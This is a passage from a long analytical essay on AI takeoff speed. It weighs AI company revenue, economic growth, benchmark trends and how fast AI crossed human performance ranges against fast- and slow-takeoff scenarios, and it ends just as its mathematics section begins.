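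Nvidia and the other chip makers earn far more from AI than the companies that sell it to users, but adding their sales to those companies' revenue would count the same money twice. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than half of what its customers paid. That money goes to data-centre companies, which use it to buy chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three also resell its models. One customer's payment can therefore appear in three companies' accounts.

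Christiano suggested cost as a possible substitute for revenue. A large company that uses its AI in its own business has no sale to record. AI is already bigger when measured by cost than by revenue. In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* reported the year's capital spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which add up to about $740 billion. Not all of that is for AI, but if it were, the ratio under the lower ceiling would be a little over 5.

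But investment depends on investors' expectations, which may be wrong. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to $895 billion of future spending, about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That spending makes sense only if revenue grows several times over.

Yudkowsky's threshold in 2021 was trillions of dollars of AI investment with matching revenues. The investment has arrived but the matching revenues have not, so his threshold is about half met. Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion of future spending promised by five companies, as The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That total includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI.

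### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes rejected the even spread. His belief in fast takeoff is about how quickly a brain-like algorithm would lead to superintelligence once it was widely understood, so it is compatible with other software making any amount of money first.

Byrnes pointed out that the law of conservation of energy does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. This is different from predicting an even spread from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe. A physicist would use other knowledge to estimate the half-life, and a wrong answer would not cast doubt on conservation of energy. In the same way, Byrnes would forecast AI revenue from what the systems can do and how large their markets are, and a failed forecast would not make him less confident in fast takeoff.

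Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed, as he uses the term, is partly a claim about that revenue. If language models transform the economy before Byrnes's general AI appears, then takeoff was slow, and the later invention matters much less for reducing the risks. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect the economic impact of earlier AI to stop at some level below that. Byrnes could put all his probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and the whole update would then come as the impact grew from the first figure to the second. But Christiano wanted to know what principle allows an impact of $1 trillion and rules out one of $10 trillion.

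Byrnes suggested that language models might level off with an impact like that of the car or the internet, which is huge by ordinary standards but would not change how people should think about general AI. He also objected to the low end of Christiano's range. He argued that nobody reasonable would have predicted that AI short of general intelligence would never earn $1 billion, because the translation industry was worth about $60 billion a year and tourists had used bad machine translation since the 1990s. If so, the fast view had put no probability on that outcome, and ruling it out could not count against the view. Byrnes conceded that this was easy to say afterwards. Christiano did not think it had been obvious that a program trained to imitate human text would be able to handle customer support or write useful code.

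They also disagreed about whether revenue adds anything to what people can see for themselves. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by language models should change their mind about something. But he thought they would learn nothing more from revenue of $1 billion a year, which was tiny compared with the over $1 trillion earned by the information technology industry. He was mostly surprised that the revenue was so low. His reply was fair in 2023, but that revenue is now nearly 200 times as large.

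### How much of the update survives

The tritium comparison is a better defense of some fast-takeoff scenarios than of others. Conservation of energy and the half-life of tritium are separate subjects, and the speed at which a brain-like algorithm would improve is nearly separate from the sales of today's chatbots. Byrnes is therefore right that those sales are barely relevant to his main claim. But the no-prior-impact scenario is by definition about the economy before takeoff, so anyone who believes it must also have a view about AI revenue.

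Where the probability should lie is still an open question. If Byrnes is right that the first $1 billion was always obvious, the range shrinks to the four powers of ten between $1 billion and $10 trillion. Revenue of nearly $200 billion has covered about 58 per cent of that range, which gives a ratio of 2.4. If $100 billion was always easy to reach, because translation, customer service and a few similar industries are so large, only two powers of ten are left. Revenue has covered 15 per cent of them, and the ratio is 1.2. If the whole prediction lay above $1 trillion, the ratio would be exactly 1.

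People who expected little impact before takeoff seldom named a figure, which makes it hard to choose among these. Yudkowsky's imagined AI companion industry at least allowed for sums around $100 billion. But few people who heard in 2015 that AI would hardly matter before the end would have imagined customers paying $200 billion a year for it. A factor of 1.5 to 2 against the no-prior-impact scenario seems a reasonable compromise. It would lower a 50 per cent probability for the scenario to between 33 and 40 per cent.

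Anyone who sets the predicted revenue range high avoids an update now but faces a larger one later. Revenue of $1 trillion would bring the ratio to 4 for a range starting at $1 billion, and to 2 for one starting at $100 billion. If revenue reached $10 trillion, every version of the scenario with a $10 trillion ceiling would fail.

Revenue may not reach that level soon. You and Bye calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together tripled their revenue in 2024, more than quadrupled it in 2025, and multiplied it by another 3.5 in roughly the first eight months of 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion. Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third, and Ehsan notes that the company has warned investors of a further, possibly sharp, slowdown. Forlini reports that OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October and November and was about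 20 per cent below the company's plans.

Still, growth of 47 per cent a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, and OpenAI lost ground partly because customers preferred rivals' models, which shifts revenue between companies within the market. You and Bye offer two explanations for the surge of early 2026. Coding agents may have become good enough in late 2025 to attract many new buyers at once, much as ChatGPT did in late 2022. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, after which its growth slowed to a tripling. In that case, growth would slow again once the new buyers had signed up. Alternatively, there may be many more such thresholds ahead, each bringing another surge of customers.

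If the market levelled off at a few hundred billion dollars for several years, it would look like the plateau that Byrnes described. Proponents of the slow view did not expect a plateau, so one would restore some of the plausibility that the no-prior-impact scenario has lost.

### The four-year doubling

Christiano's 2018 essay used a much more demanding measure, defining slow takeoff as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, which Christiano took as the normal rate, doubling takes 23 years.

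No such doubling has begun. The economy of the United States, home to the leading AI companies, grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised official estimate that Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). That is fast for a rich country, but at that rate the economy would take more than 16 years to double. The estimate went up partly because of business investment in data centres and other AI equipment. Building a data centre raises output in the year of construction, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive.

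Productivity is a better guide to whether AI is doing people's work, because it compares business output with the hours people work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour had grown 2.1 per cent from a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years.

These numbers are close to Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast of about 5 per cent growth, and they do not conflict with the revenue figures. In an estimate by You and Bye, the whole generative AI market is about a thousandth of the world economy. If all of it had appeared in one year, world growth would have risen from 3 per cent to about 3.1 per cent.

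In 2026 Adam Scholl used the four-year test to challenge people who thought that events had already favoured slow takeoff. He argued that takeoff, by Christiano's definition, has not started, so people have hardly had a chance to observe whether it will be slow. Anyone who thinks that it has started, or who expects superhuman AI within a year or two, should call it fast. Christiano had predicted that weaker AI would bring growth of perhaps 50 per cent a year, years before incredibly powerful AI emerged, and growth in 2026 is nowhere near that rate. Scholl himself does not think that takeoff has begun, and does not expect superhuman AI so soon.

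One reply to Scholl was that people used to picture takeoff too simply. Current AI is better than most people at some things and worse at others, and it already speeds up programming and mathematics, so takeoff may have begun in a form that nobody had modelled. Scholl answered that the conditions are not so different, because Christiano's prediction was largely about the state of society when transformative AI arrives, and uneven abilities do not change that.

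The test is somewhat easier to pass than it sounds, because the four years can include past years of ordinary growth. The table shows the growth needed after the end of 2026, assuming world output grew 3 per cent a year until then.

| Four-year doubling complete by the end of | Growth needed in each year from 2027 |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 83 per cent |
| 2028 | 37 per cent |
| 2029 | 25 per cent |
| 2030 | 19 per cent |

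The growth figures therefore count against a takeoff that is both soon and slow. Someone who expects AI to be doubling the economy every year by 2029 must either predict growth of around 37 per cent a year in 2027 and 2028 or accept that the takeoff will be fast by Christiano's test. Growth in 2026 is almost no help in judging a takeoff expected in 2045.

An invented example shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose someone thinks takeoff is equally likely to come before 2029 or after it, and equally likely to be fast or slow in each case, which puts 25 per cent on each of the four combinations. Ordinary growth in 2026 would be expected under three of them but would have a probability of, say, 10 per cent under the early, slow one. After seeing ordinary growth, the person should raise their probability of fast takeoff from 50 per cent to about 65, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. That roughly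 cancels the cautious version of the update from revenue. For someone who initially gave early takeoff only 10 per cent, the ratio is 1.1, and revenue remains the stronger evidence.

Scholl is right about the test, but his conclusion that there has been little chance to gather evidence is a bit too strong. Christiano turned to revenue in 2023 because output responds so late.

### Small before takeoff, or small beside it

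If "no prior impact" means that AI stays a curiosity until it becomes superhuman, the scenario can no longer happen. That was the $10 million end of Christiano's range, and the market is now about 20,000 times larger. But the phrase can also mean that AI's earlier effect on the economy will be small compared with what follows. That could still be true of a $200 billion industry, or even a $2 trillion one, if the economy then began doubling every year. AI has not brought any country's growth near 30 per cent, so a direct jump from ordinary to explosive growth is still possible.

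Byrnes gave two reasons why the difference between a slow and a fast takeoff might matter. A slow takeoff would produce smaller failures first, similar enough to the dangerous ones to learn from, and it would change the world so much that plans made today would no longer fit. He thought language models could become as important as the internet without either happening. Christiano replied that the benefits come gradually. He thought that by the time AI brought in $10 trillion a year, the world would probably have changed and prepared a good deal, even though his formal test would still be undecided.

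### When ability outruns adoption

AI's impact could stay small until takeoff even if its abilities improve smoothly throughout, because customers may adopt it more slowly than laboratories improve it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages: technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They argue that some disagreement about AI forecasts arises because people are forecasting different stages.

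AI researchers expect a long delay between AI surpassing people and the full automation of labour. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to take literally, since changes in wording alone can move such answers by ten to fifteen years. But it suggests that many of the people who build AI would not be surprised to see an extremely capable system in an economy that still ran mostly on human work.

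OpenAI's early revenue is a small example of the delay. The company began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 and for more than two years earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year from it. Then it released a further-trained version with a simple chat interface, and sales grew more than tenfold within a year. You and Bye think a similar backlog exists now. They write that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people found uses for what the models can already do. Annual revenue therefore understates what the best systems could do for their users, and more so when a company has stronger unreleased models.

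In some industries the delay has little to do with the technology, as in Yudkowsky's example of vaccine approval. AI research has fewer such obstacles. A company that trains a better model can use it to help develop the next one the same week, without needing a regulator's permission or any customers. If AI research is automated first and the rest of the economy follows years later, progress could accelerate sharply inside a few companies while everyone else is still learning to use an older product. Growth and productivity figures would reflect that acceleration only very late.

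How much impact AI has by then depends on the time available. In a naive extrapolation by You and Bye, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast, AI revenue triples every year and matches the present world economy in about six years. At that rate, starting from $200 billion in August 2026, revenue would pass $1 trillion in early 2028 and $10 trillion in early 2030. If AI systems took over AI research in 2028 and takeoff followed within months, revenue would still be far below the tens of trillions that the slow view requires, even though it had never fallen behind its trend.

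In 2023 Christiano called this view the most realistic way to believe in fast takeoff without making predictions about existing systems. It requires only the beliefs that general AI will arrive soon, based on reasoning about general AI itself, and that the economy cannot absorb new technology fast enough to keep up. Someone with this view can accept every revenue figure in this section and expect next year's to be higher.

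## Benchmark trends: how smooth progress was and the large-jump scenario

The sudden step that the large-jump scenario predicts should appear in benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. On the best-known index of general ability, the largest step since GPT-4 equaled about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. But the apparent size of a step depends on the scale, and the two common scales give very different results for the same models.

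### How the two scales work

Any one benchmark is useful only for a short time. Weak models all score near zero on it and very strong ones near 100 per cent, so it can only rank the models in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining about 40 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

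score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) scores 50 per cent. If the slope (α) is 1, a model one unit better scores 73 per cent, and a model two units better scores 88. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the published scores at once, which lets it compare models with no benchmark in common.

The ECI's zero and unit are conventions, like those of the Celsius scale. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this does not mean GPT-5 is 15 per cent better. If the leading models' ECI scores rise in a straight line, their odds of success on any given benchmark multiply by the same factor every year. If that factor is 4 on some benchmark, a score of 20 per cent rises to 50 per cent after one year, 80 per cent after two and 94 per cent after three.

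METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its scale on how long skilled people take to do a task. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, describe the original version, which had 170 tasks. They ranged from small pieces of programming to research problems that take an expert about eight hours. If people need time t for a task, a model's chance p of completing it is

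p = σ(β(log h − log t))

METR estimates β and h for each model. The model has a one-half chance of completing a task when the task's length, t, equals h, which METR calls the model's time horizon. In its original study, METR found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. This growth forms a straight line only when horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale.

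The two formulas have the same form, with log h replacing capability and log t replacing difficulty. Steady progress on the ECI therefore tends to look like exponential progress in time horizons.

### One advance at several sizes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. Epoch AI scores them at 149.97 and 154.98. The 5-point gain equals about four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, so on this scale Opus 4.6 was a good but ordinary update.

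METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. That gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings, or nine months of progress at the original rate of one doubling every seven months.

Whether progress was smooth depends on the measure. One reason not to treat minutes as units of ability is that AI would then have advanced further in those ten weeks than in its whole previous history, which hardly anyone would say. But there is no more reason to treat the ECI as the true scale. Its intervals come from the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, just as the intervals between IQ scores come from how psychologists construct the test.

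A more robust measure of a jump is how many months later the earlier trend would have reached the new model's score. Converting the chart from minutes to logarithms does not change that number. The choice of trend still matters, because a record-breaking score lies beyond all the earlier data and the trend has to be extrapolated to reach it. A linear trend would reach Opus 4.6's 719 minutes much later than an exponential one, so it would make the jump look much larger. AI Impacts had the same difficulty with the SS Great Eastern.

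### The 2024 trend break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of several mathematics tests, and scores on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It fitted eight curves of score against time in years to each measure.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
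|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest | Constant for each kind, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
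| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as fast as p dictates |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch judged each curve by its predictions. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted the curves to models up to June 2024 and measured how far later scores fell from each. They then added one model at a time to the fitted data and repeated the test until the data ran out. Their main criterion was the error over the next six months. The broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, such as counting only record-setting models or only the main releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

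Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions.

Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so the study could not establish whether the pace changed once or was still rising. It also could not isolate the cause, because within a few months companies had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, give models more computing power for each answer, and have them write out their reasoning.

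The estimated size of the break has changed slightly. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the ECI rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, and found that time horizons began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024. With data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, the fitted lines for the two groups were at about 132.6 and 137.3. That gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

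The change of slope mattered more than the jump. The old and new trend lines move apart by almost 8 points a year, so by autumn 2025 the leading models were two years ahead of the old trend. Reasoning training took about a year to produce that lead. AI Impacts often found a jump together with a change of slope in older technologies.

Part of the acceleration may come from the tests. Around 2024, benchmark makers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning training improves most. The newer tests also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. An index that increasingly relies on such tests could speed up without any change in the growth of general ability. METR's task collection has a similar weakness. Roughly the easiest quarter of it is very short software tasks, most of the rest is longer ones, and the trend bends upwards at about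 the point where models finish the short tasks. If both scales have the same flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it appears.

WeirdML shows no acceleration, and because it is a single test, a changing mix of benchmarks could not affect it. Epoch suggests another reason for the difference from the other measures, that companies had not trained their models to work under such tight restrictions. There is only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to tell which explanation is right. Epoch also warns that the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

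### Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest candidate for a jump since then is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, because it considered the model too dangerous for general release given its skill at attacking software.

The largest estimated speedup comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, which uses a different set of benchmarks and covers only Anthropic's models. If the trend changed at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.3 times as fast. At that rate, the two months between Opus 4.6 and the new model brought more than eight months of progress at the earlier pace. But the faster pace depends on that single new model. If Anthropic had announced it after four months instead of two, the estimated pace would have been about half as high. Moving the change back by one model, to Opus 4.5, cuts the speedup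 from 4.3 times to 1.9.

The analysis *How good is Mythos?* compares Mythos with models from every laboratory. Using the benchmarks Epoch uses, it estimates an ECI score of 160.4, one month ahead of the general trend. Replacing a flawed coding test with a better one and adding some other tests raises the estimate to 161.5, two months ahead. The uncertainty ranges run from one month behind the trend to four and a half months ahead.

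Much of the jump on Anthropic's chart was therefore Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 158.6 a month before the Mythos Preview announcement, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was at 155. Sixteen days after the announcement, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. The dates also make Mythos Preview appear further above the trend, because the trend counts other models from their public release. Claude Fable 5, the first model in this family on general sale, came out in June and was only half a point above the trend.

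The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how a faulty test can produce a jump. Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent on it, ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend. But OpenAI had found defects in at least 82 of the test's 500 problems, many of which rejected correct solutions. *How good is Mythos?* points out that a model should hardly be able to score above 84 per cent without luck, cheating or having memorised the answers. Anthropic denied that memorisation was the main explanation.

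The evidence for a real jump is strongest in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had used fewer cyber tests and estimated three weeks, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end. The two analyses disagree most directly about CyberGym, a test containing 1,507 past vulnerabilities, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8. The earlier analysis treats these close scores as its best evidence against a large jump, but Epoch AI suspects that unclear instructions keep scores down and that both models are practically at the ceiling.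 Some of the other early results came from a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview. The two models were far apart on newer, harder tests that the earlier analysis did not include, so Epoch's seven months is the better estimate for cyber skills.

The evidence for a jump in *finding* vulnerabilities is weaker. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of computing to search for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

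### The November 2026 scores

Epoch AI fitted its September trend to record-setting models up to June. The trend predicted a score of 167.9 for a new record-setter on 9 November, with a 90 per cent interval from about 164.4 to 173.9. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that day. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which is about five months ahead of the trend. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

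The comparison may be off by a point or two, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index (ECI) as new results arrive. Fable 5's score, for instance, was 161.0 in the August data and 162.5 in September's. A second company soon reached a similar level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) places OpenAI's new model beside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee when Hong tested them on tasks from the organisation's own work, so a record ECI score does not show that a model can replace Epoch's staff.

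The record rose by 11.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, or about 27 points a year, nearly twice the earlier pace. The expected score in November would have been about 174 if the pace had doubled in June and about 168 if it had not. Assuming the same scatter around both predictions, a score of 174 is about four times as probable under the doubled pace. That ratio overstates the evidence for a doubling, because June was chosen as the starting point after the result was known. METR also found faster progress at Anthropic that month, using the company's internal data.

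Epoch AI tested how soon the index would reveal such a change by simulating data with one sudden doubling of the pace. Its method reliably detected the doubling within two to three months. At current rates, a doubling adds only 2 to 4 points to the trend in that time, which is less than the ordinary scatter of a single model, so detecting it requires many models with scores on many benchmarks. Epoch notes that a real acceleration might begin gradually, which the method does not yet handle well. The index also dates models by their release, so it would not show faster progress inside a company until the company released the resulting models.

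### Two years in one step

A jump large enough for the large-jump scenario would be much easier to notice. In his comments on Byrnes's post, Greenblatt estimated the chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress, which he equated with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms). He put the chance at about 10 per cent before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 per cent before AI is vastly superhuman.

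At the recent pace, the top ECI score rises 28 points in two years, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024, and GPT-5.4 Pro, the best of March 2026. A two-year jump would have meant going from one to the other with no models scoring in between.

| Candidate | Measure | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Time until another model passed it on the ECI | About 1 |
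| First reasoning models, September 2024 | Gap between the two ECI trends | 0.7 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's models only, steepest slope | 0.5 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Epoch's cyber benchmarks | 0.6 (0.25 to 1.1) |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General benchmarks, all laboratories | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | ECI | 0.4 |

None of these comes near 2. By Greenblatt's conversion, even the seven-month jump in cyber skills corresponds to about a 6-fold increase in effective compute, compared with his 400-fold. GPT-4 is the hardest to judge, because scores from before 2023 are too uncertain to establish a reliable earlier trend. Its year at the top is the longest lead Epoch AI has found. The second longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

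How much this counts against the large-jump scenario depends on how often its defenders expected such jumps. Suppose two-year jumps come at random, on average once every N years. The probability of seeing none in the 3.7 years between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2 is then e^(−3.7/N). The table compares this with the view that such jumps never happen.

| Average time between two-year jumps | Probability of none in 3.7 years | Likelihood ratio against |
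|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16 per cent | 6.4 |
| 5 years | 48 per cent | 2.1 |
| 10 years | 69 per cent | 1.4 |
| 50 years | 93 per cent | 1.1 |

Yudkowsky's 2021 examples of surprising progress were AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, all within about five years. Someone who took them as typical, and as large enough to count as jumps, would have expected a jump every two years or so. The record since 2023 is fairly strong evidence against that. The comparison is imperfect because two of the three were advances in a single narrow field, and an index of general ability would have diluted them.

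The record counts only slightly against Greenblatt's estimate. If he expected full automation of AI research in about five years, his 10 per cent implies one jump in roughly fifty years, for which the ratio is only 1.1. He also thinks jumps become more plausible as computing power grows, as more people do AI research, and especially as AI takes over much of that research. Most of the risk he describes would then lie in future years.

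### A smooth line made of breakthroughs

A defender of large jumps can also argue that the smooth trend is itself a chain of separate inventions. Ge and colleagues treat a model's time horizon as a product of component technologies, mainly the pretrained base model and the reasoning training added to it. Each component follows an S-curve, with fast growth at first and a plateau later. In a simplified version with k technologies, which mature at regular intervals of length a, overall ability at time x is

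f(x) = σ(x − a) · σ(x − 2a) · … · σ(x − ka)

On a logarithmic chart, the slope of this curve is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet matured. With three technologies, the slope starts at 3 and falls by 1 as each matures, until it reaches 0. Growth can stay exponential only if researchers keep adding new technologies to replace the mature ones.

Ge and colleagues fitted S-curves to METR's data up to November 2025 and concluded that a plateau was about as plausible as continued exponential growth. With a single S-curve, the midpoint of progress fell in June 2025. With a two-component version, it fell in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

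Later results count against the single curve. An S-curve that has passed its midpoint is already more than halfway to its ceiling, so it cannot double again, but the time horizon grew about 2.5-fold between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The ECI also shows no sign of the later slowdown, and it rose faster than its trend in the five months after June 2026. Ge and colleagues did say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

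Their point about breakthroughs does not depend on those dates. If only two or three large inventions produced the trend since 2019, its smoothness reflects their size and timing, and the next could be bigger. Of these inventions, reasoning training has the most detailed benchmark record. It brought nine months of progress at once and then a steeper trend, and its gains reached the public through a series of models, including o1, o3 and GPT-5. If OpenAI and its rivals had released nothing between the last of the older models and GPT-5, the public would have seen a jump equal to nearly two years of progress at the old pace, though progress inside the laboratories would have been just as gradual.

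A shortage of computing power also slowed the effects of earlier inventions. When the transformer appeared in 2017, no one had a computer that could train anything like GPT-4, and the industry needed years to build one. Someone who finds an equally important method in 2026 could try it almost immediately in an existing data centre. The method would still have to work well at that size, but the wait for bigger computers, which spread the transformer's effects over six years, would be much shorter.

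## Comparisons with human performance: how fast AI crossed the human range

The human-range scenario concerns how AI compares with people, so scales that only rank models against one another cannot test it. In the fields with usable records, AI took between three and fifty years, not days or weeks, to go from beginner level to the level of the best people. The recent crossings were much faster than the old ones.

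### One chart, two claims

The scenario owes much to a chart that Yudkowsky drew in his lectures and explained in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). The chart shows intelligence as a line that begins with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the "village idiot" and Einstein almost on the same spot, and continues far to the right. In everyday life, he wrote, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top. He placed the two close together because he reasoned that all human brains have the same parts. Einstein may have had a few small genetic "engine tweaks", but the chimpanzee is much further away in design. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged way off on the right.

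The essay argues that there is vast room above human intelligence. Many readers also took the chart to mean that AI would go from village idiot to Einstein almost at once. That follows only if it takes little time to get from one design to a similar one. Two cars of the same model can differ greatly in top speed if one has a faulty fuel pump, but engineers inventing the car from scratch may still need years to get from the slower speed to the faster one.

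AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that although human brains are very alike, people's performance on the tasks they care about varies widely compared with the range of performance below human level. It also warns against drawing the opposite conclusion, because people would probably vary a lot whatever the nature of intelligence. Brain anatomy therefore doesn't settle how fast AI should cross the human range.

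### What Yudkowsky took back

In 2025 a social media user wrote that the chart had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, partly out of "youthful idealism". In his defence, he said that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1, and that the distance was less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He had also won the one clear bet that his peers made against him on the subject.

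The exchange puzzled Scholl, who had read the essay as a claim about how much intelligence is possible. On that reading, nothing that language models have done counts against it. Yudkowsky then clarified that he had conceded only that he was wrong about speed, meaning the time between "apparently a village idiot" and "apparently Einstein", and not about how far intelligence can go beyond Einstein's.

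One commenter thought it was too soon to call even this a mistake. The best language models barely reasoned until late 2024, and eight months later two of them reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school pupils. If they reached Einstein's level within another couple of years, the chart would look right in hindsight.

Others answered that "fast takeoff" used to mean something much faster. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had defined "fast" as weeks or hours. Alexander described a hard takeoff in which a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis 26 months after OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

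### Crossing times by field

To compare fields fairly, the table measures the same interval in each, from when AI first matches a human beginner to when it outperforms the best people.

| Field | AI matches a beginner | AI outperforms the best people | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
| Contest programming | 2021 | 2025 | 4 |
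| Mathematics | About 2022 | 2026, with a human partner | 4 |

Chess has the best data because players have numerical ratings. A beginner has about 800 points, and the highest rating any person had reached by 2020 was 2,882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the time from a 1957 program rated roughly 800 to the point when the program Rybka reached 2,902. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating.

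Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year while crossing the human range and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best program reached 3,558. Their progress did not speed up within the human range or stop above it. Chess therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that there is room for improvement above the human level, but counts against his claim that AI would cross the human range quickly.

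Go programs were already better than beginners by 1987, but Grace (2020) could not establish when they had passed them (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and by October a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against that one. According to AI Impacts, AI also took over thirty years to cross the human range in draughts, and about twenty years just to get from beginner to high professional level in StarCraft, a strategy video game.

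AI crossed the human range quickly in image recognition partly because that range is so narrow. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the beginners were five people who took the test without training, and their median score was 81 per cent with five guesses per picture. The "best" person was a researcher who scored about 95 per cent after practising on a few hundred images. Nobody competes seriously at this task, so a real champion might have stayed ahead of AI for longer.

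The programming row begins with Codex, which could write short functions from a description, as a novice can. It ends in September 2025, when an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best student team solved eleven. Contest problems are short and have definite answers. In ordinary software work, where a project can take weeks and the instructions are vague, AI has not yet passed the best people.

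### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

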